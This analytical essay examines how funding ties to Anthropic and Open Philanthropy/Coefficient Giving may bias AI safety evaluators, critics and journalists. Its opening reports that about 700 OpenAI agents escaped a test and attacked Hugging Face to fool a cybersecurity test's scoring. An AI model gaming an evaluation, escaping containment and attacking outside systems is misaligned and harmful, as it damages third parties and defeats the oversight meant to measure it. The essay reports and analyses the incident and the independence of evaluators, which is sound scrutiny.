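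METR ran the investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 breach, and Redwood had a smaller part. According to Albergotti's *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attacks on Hugging Face in an attempt to fool the scoring of a cybersecurity test. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment from the company. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* identifies them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR.

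So one of the three worked for a Coefficient Giving grantee, and Cotra had worked for the funder itself. Greenblatt now appears on METR's staff list. Their interests could have pulled them in several directions:

| Interest | Likely pull on the findings | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hope that OpenAI will grant access again | Softer on OpenAI | Fairly strong, for any outside investigator |
| The funder's wish to defend its 2017 grant to OpenAI | Softer on OpenAI | Very weak |
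| The funder's personal ties to Anthropic | Harsher on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival | Weak |
| A career spent warning about uncontrolled AI | More alarming | Moderate |
| Redwood's hope of another grant | Towards whatever it thinks the funder wants | Weak so soon after $36 million |

The fourth interest applies to the funder too. Berger told Smith that recent progress in AI had made the funder's early bets in the field "look quite prescient". An incident in which agents escape from a test and attack another company supports the case for those bets and for more spending on work like Redwood's. If the funder's views affected the investigation, they are more likely to have made the incident look worse than to have made OpenAI look better.

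OpenAI's control over the evidence threatened the investigation more than Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving did, and it would have been a problem without the grant. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that the investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. One commenter argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control, partly because it could redact content, and that the report should not be called independent. That may be too strong, since companies have legitimate secrets and an outsider who sees only some of the evidence can still find serious faults.

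If Anthropic's agents had caused the breach, the funder's ties and the hope of future access would both have been reasons for leniency, so an investigator who depended on Coefficient Giving would have deserved more suspicion than Greenblatt does.

### Who may review Anthropic

Transformer reported that Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. This rule is in some tension with Karnofsky's remark that Anthropic employees could become major donors to those same reviewers.

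A donation does not obviously count as a financial interest. A nonprofit that owns Anthropic shares plainly has one, even if it received them as a gift. A nonprofit that gets half its budget in cash from Anthropic's staff owns nothing in the company, but it has more to lose from a harsh review than someone with a few shares in a pension. A recusal rule limited to ownership would still disqualify the person with the pension and not the nonprofit.

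METR's ban on donations from company employees deals with most of this. METR has already done this kind of review, publishing one of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks in October 2025 (METR). Other reviewers would need similar rules, or at least a low limit on gifts from the company's staff. Barnes's old limit of half would be far too high for a group whose main job was reviewing one company.

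In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, so this is better than leaving the choice to executives who do, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a section on choosing reviewers. A requirement to publish each reviewer's income from Anthropic's staff would fit there.

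### What each remedy would fix

The proposed remedies address different ways a tie can soften criticism, so adopting a good one can still leave the actual problem unsolved.

Selling the shares would remove a financial reason to protect Anthropic. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's stake will probably be free to sell by mid-May 2027. Any single critic is unlikely to cost the nonprofit much, so the main benefit would be to reassure grantees, which a private sale by an unnamed nonprofit would not do. Selling would also not remove conflicts of interest that arise from marriages and friendships.

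A firewall would stop conflicted donors from influencing particular grants. Good Ventures could commit a fixed sum for several years to groups that monitor AI companies, and let staff without ties to those companies choose the recipients. Something like this used to exist informally. A commenter on lukeprog's quick takes recalled that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy referred to it, but that the relationship had since changed and trust had partly broken down. The old arrangement would not have satisfied critics, because Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were among the people choosing the grants when the donors interfered least. A firewall is only useful if the people behind it have no serious conflicts and the donors can't punish them by cutting the next commitment.

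Published recusals would let outsiders check whether conflicts of interest affected grants. Coefficient Giving could protect its staff's privacy by leaving out names and details, for example by stating on a grant page only that one employee with a close tie to Anthropic took no part in the decision. In a small team, some readers would guess who it was, but they would learn much less than they did from the old disclosures. Rejected applications, which matter most to critics such as Elmore, have no grant page. For these, Coefficient Giving could publish a yearly count of the applications from AI companies' critics that it declined, and how many of those decisions involved someone with a tie to the company.

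Long unconditional grants would make it safer for grantees to speak. A director with yearly funding is always within 12 months of a renewal, while one with a three-year grant is that close only a third of the time. This would probably help more than any other single change, because it would work whether the director's fear of losing funding is unfounded or the funder is as biased as its harshest critics believe. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI such a grant in 2017, with three years of money to spend as it liked.

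Open Philanthropy has given some safety groups long grants. In September 2025 it recommended $28.675 million over three years for FAR AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, though for stated purposes such as expanding its research team and starting a governance team. A long grant only delays the risk of losing funding over an unwelcome report, since the funder can still remember the report when the grant ends. It gives no protection if the funder can stop the later payments. Long grants also leave less money for new groups.

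Having more funders would reduce what a grantee loses by offending one of them, but the number of funders is a poor measure of that loss. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several principal supporters for commitments made in 2025. If the total included the September grant from Coefficient Giving, that grant made up about 96 per cent of a total just over $30 million, or 82 per cent of $35 million. FAR.AI would therefore depend on Coefficient Giving for most of its budget, despite having several other supporters.

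The new funders must also have different ties from the old one. If a group replaced half its Coefficient Giving money with gifts from Anthropic's employees, it would have two sources of income and more reason to go easy on Anthropic than before. Money from Pew or Packard would make it more independent, but large general foundations have many other causes to support, and a small group may not have the staff or reputation to win their grants.

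## The accusation that funded critics serve Anthropic

The ties to Anthropic can also hurt a group that has never softened its criticism of anyone. If the group's funder has donors who backed Anthropic, OpenAI can dismiss the group's criticism as help for a rival, and opponents of regulation can claim that Anthropic would profit from the rules the group wants. Even if the group is sincere and correct, it may fail to persuade people who have no time to check these accusations.

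An EA Forum commenter described this danger in 2025, when the forum's users thought effective altruists' Anthropic shares might be worth $5–30 billion or more. The commenter argued that a movement has a conflict of interest if its members believe their allies hold a fortune in one company's shares and hope it will be spent on the movement's goals. Policymakers who knew about the shares could reasonably expect effective altruists to prove that their proposals were unbiased, which is hard in a technical field that changes quickly. The commenter added that OpenAI, among others, would have reason to keep raising the conflict if effective altruists gained influence.

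A critic's known ties can make a true accusation less convincing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI broke a safety promise. A disinterested group would accuse OpenAI 80 per cent of the time if the company had broken the promise and 10 per cent of the time if it hadn't, so an accusation from that group would raise the reader's estimate to 89 per cent. A group that wanted to hurt OpenAI might make the accusation 90 per cent of the time if it was true and 45 per cent of the time if it was false, so its accusation would raise the estimate only to 67 per cent. By the same logic, criticism of Anthropic is more convincing from a group that has a reason to protect the company.

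A critic's funding should lead readers to discount only the claims they have to take on trust. Anyone can read a leaked bill, and a bad clause in it is just as bad no matter who funded the critic who pointed it out.

### The Washington fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Fortune, 2023). Critics feared the fellows' network would distract Congress by pushing it to focus on long-term risks. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" (Tani, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, 2025). A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new, well-funded policy groups, most of them linked to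 effective altruism. Some wanted limits on developing advanced models.

At the time, critics accused the network of helping OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The New American, a right-wing magazine that retold Politico's story, quoted the AI researcher Deborah Raji. She argued that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license AI developers because only a few rich companies, those in its own network, could cope with licensing. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. Levine denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

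Raji's economic point is sound. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a start-up might have to close, while Anthropic would pay about 0.03 per cent of its revenue, at the annual rate it reported before its listing. But almost any rule costs small companies proportionally more, so wanting rules is weak evidence of wanting to help large ones. The better evidence for a conflict of interest is that in 2023 Muehlhauser was leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy while he sat on Anthropic's board.

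### OpenAI's questions about who pays

OpenAI began asking who funded its critics in 2025, during its legal fight with Musk. It subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that OpenAI wanted their communications about Musk and about Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several groups opposed its restructuring after Musk sued, and that this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case.

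OpenAI also asked for a lot of material with no obvious connection to Musk, including Encode's communications about SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report on safety. It sent a similar subpoena to the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston. Johnston, who had produced a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, learned of the subpoena when a man with legal papers knocked on his door one August evening, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that the subpoena demanded his communications with journalists and lawmakers. Kwon told critics that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that it was not suing the groups.

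Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that Musk did not fund the group and had never spoken to its staff. In a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

The EA Forum commenter correctly expected OpenAI to question its critics' funding, but OpenAI looked for evidence of funding from Musk, not Anthropic. So a safety group can't protect itself just by avoiding donors with Anthropic shares, because an accuser can name another rival. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff that OpenAI was wrong about a Musk-led conspiracy, since much of the safety community was quite critical of Musk's AI company.

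The subpoenas also frightened nonprofit leaders. Many of those Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. No one has published evidence this direct that Open Philanthropy's grants discourage criticism of an AI company, and in this case the pressure came from the company itself.

When NBC News reported on the subpoenas, OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the reporter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms, was paying the reporter, and one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure without announcing it. Tani reported that OpenAI objected to the payment, not the reporting. Coefficient Giving also funds Tarbell, but the complaint Tani described was about the Future of Life Institute.

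OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the funding. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, answered that the centre never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving said it was not involved in coverage decisions. Tani thought editors should be wary of such arrangements, but found that Tarbell's fellows had published scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic.

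A funder can still change what the public reads, without interfering with any article, by paying for more reporters on one subject. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out that Tarbell had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, while newsrooms were laying off staff. But OpenAI also funds journalism. In July 2026 it promised $5 million and another $3 million in technology credits to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). By the standard OpenAI applied to NBC, newsrooms that benefit from this funding should disclose it when they cover the company.

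### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the accusation specifically about Anthropic in October 2025. He was responding to a speech in which the company's co-founder Jack Clark described his fears about AI. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Sacks as accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening people into passing laws that would burden start-ups with paperwork.

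The next month he turned to the donors, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that wanted strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She calculated that a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, had spent more than $1 billion on AI's existential risks, and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg (2025) that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them.

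Open Philanthropy was the largest funder, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse SB 53. Both facts are well documented, but the commercial motive is an inference. SB 53 is a poor example of that motive because its reporting requirements apply to large companies like Anthropic, not the start-ups Sacks wanted to protect. Zeff added that a sophisticated strategy would probably not have made an enemy of the federal government. The government can do Anthropic a lot of harm. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that it put export controls on the company's Fable model in the summer of 2026 and later lifted them.

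Sacks also cited polls in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to the effect of "propaganda money" on American opinion. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a government priority. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that Americans mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks that the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, people should have come to share the donors' fears.

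Sacks was still repeating the charge in August 2026, after he had left the post, according to Fortune (2026).

### Bass's claim about METR and the Tarbell Center

On 14 September 2026, shortly after Amodei proposed that outside evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), made a financial argument for the suspicion. He wrote that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, that their value had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He called Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of a network that included METR and Tarbell. He argued that these groups depend on Anthropic's survival, that Tarbell spreads alarm about AI while METR offers the solution, and that both grow richer as the shares rise. He concluded, "The evaluator is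 on Anthropic's payroll," and called for a congressional investigation.

Good Ventures may well own the shares, but no one has confirmed it. Two months after Bass's post, Levine still declined to name the nonprofit that received them. Tax records don't yet show who did, because the latest filing in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers 2024 and the couple transferred the shares in early 2025. Still, the filing makes Bass's claim about the portfolio plausible. At the end of 2024 the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets and $175 million in liabilities. If its other investments had kept their value, another $7.7 billion of shares would have made up almost half of the total.

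His claim about METR's funding is much weaker. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters and takes no money from AI companies. One of its largest known gifts, about $17 million, came from the Audacious Project in 2024, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. Some of Moskovitz's money could reach METR through pooled funds, but Pew, Packard and the British government would survive if Anthropic failed. Bass's post leaves out a better example, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR lists as a supporter.

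Bass's description of dependence fits other groups much better. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI about $26 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient Giving is also the primary funder of Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. Bass's accusation is therefore stronger against Tarbell than against METR, if Good Ventures holds the shares.

Even so, the foundation would survive losing them. On the 2024 figures, it would have about $7.8 billion left, enough to cover that year's expenses twenty times, or nearly eight years of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving's staff expected it to spend on AI in 2026. Open Philanthropy was also funding AI safety groups years before Anthropic existed. If Anthropic failed, Open Philanthropy's grantees would probably face smaller budgets and tougher competition for grants, and that prospect could still influence a director. But Bass exaggerates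 in claiming that the network would be crippled or die.

METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is a more serious problem than the shares. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued two days after Bass that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to withdraw. These problems would exist even without Moskovitz's money. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access, and listed operational independence among the things an evaluator needs, which METR will find hard to achieve while Anthropic controls its access.

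The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman made the structural case without Bass's theory of a doom machine. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity funded by their investors paid for the groups that inspected them. He anticipated the reply that some donors had moved their stakes to charities, and answered that the overall structure mattered more than any individual's actions. He applied METR's own policy test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

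Bak-Coleman (2026) is right that giving shares to a charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the charity pays for the evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he also found that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, lets donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. The forum could close that gap with one more rule. But a map of connections can't show which company the people on it favour. One of his examples is Guidelight, whose chief executive had worked at OpenAI and at Longview. Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

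### Whether alarm is good for Anthropic

Bass's theory also holds only if alarm about AI makes Anthropic more valuable. Alarm could convince customers that the models are powerful, or bring rules that Anthropic can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. But it could also lead governments to delay Anthropic's models or stop it from building new ones. Mild alarm that results in reporting requirements may well help the company, but a halt would be disastrous for it.

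Bass treated Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as a product of the network, but Coxon is a bad example for Bass's accusation. Nolan reported that on the day Anthropic went public, Coxon joined more than 100 people outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Anthropic has told investors that it expects to rely on this method, so a ban would directly threaten its plans.

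METR's most prominent report on Anthropic is harder to classify. On 5 November, two weeks before the listing, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the main finding was that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, although Amodei was calling for a slowdown. That made Amodei look inconsistent, but it might have pleased investors. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to keep it from other developers. An evaluator trying to promote Anthropic would have had no reason to draw attention to the redactions, though the public still has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

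### Two charges that predict different conduct

Critics can go easy on Anthropic to protect their grants just by leaving things out, but to serve the company they have to do something for it, such as attacking its rivals unfairly or promoting the rules it wants.

| Conduct | If grantees are afraid to offend Anthropic | If grantees work to benefit Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of OpenAI | As much as it deserves | More than it deserves |
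| A bill that Anthropic drafted | Silence or mild complaints | Support |
| Rules that burden small companies | No particular view | Support |
| A ban that would stop Anthropic's research | Silence | Opposition |

Transformer's attack on Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 is evidence against both charges, at least for that grantee. People who make the charges also disagree about what the funder did. Elmore believes Open Philanthropy refused to fund a campaign for a pause because the funder serves Anthropic. Sacks and Bass think the same money pays for doom-mongering that serves Anthropic, and Weiss-Blatt's map of the groups behind it includes some that want a moratorium. A wish to help Anthropic can't easily explain both refusing to fund calls for a halt and paying for them.

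The earlier formula for comparing funded and unfunded groups can also separate the two kinds of bias. In its invented example, 80 per cent of funded groups criticised OpenAI and 40 per cent criticised Anthropic, compared with 70 and 60 per cent of unfunded groups. The gap between the companies was therefore 30 points larger among the funded groups. Softness towards Anthropic accounts for 20 of those points, and extra criticism of OpenAI accounts for the other 10. This works only if the two sets of groups would be equally outspoken without the money.

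Both charges could be true of the same group without anyone intending to help Anthropic. A director who is nervous about offending the company but still has reports to publish may spend the year investigating OpenAI instead. A group whose staff think Anthropic is the safest developer may do the same, and may favour the reporting rules Anthropic supports over a halt to development, which the company would oppose.
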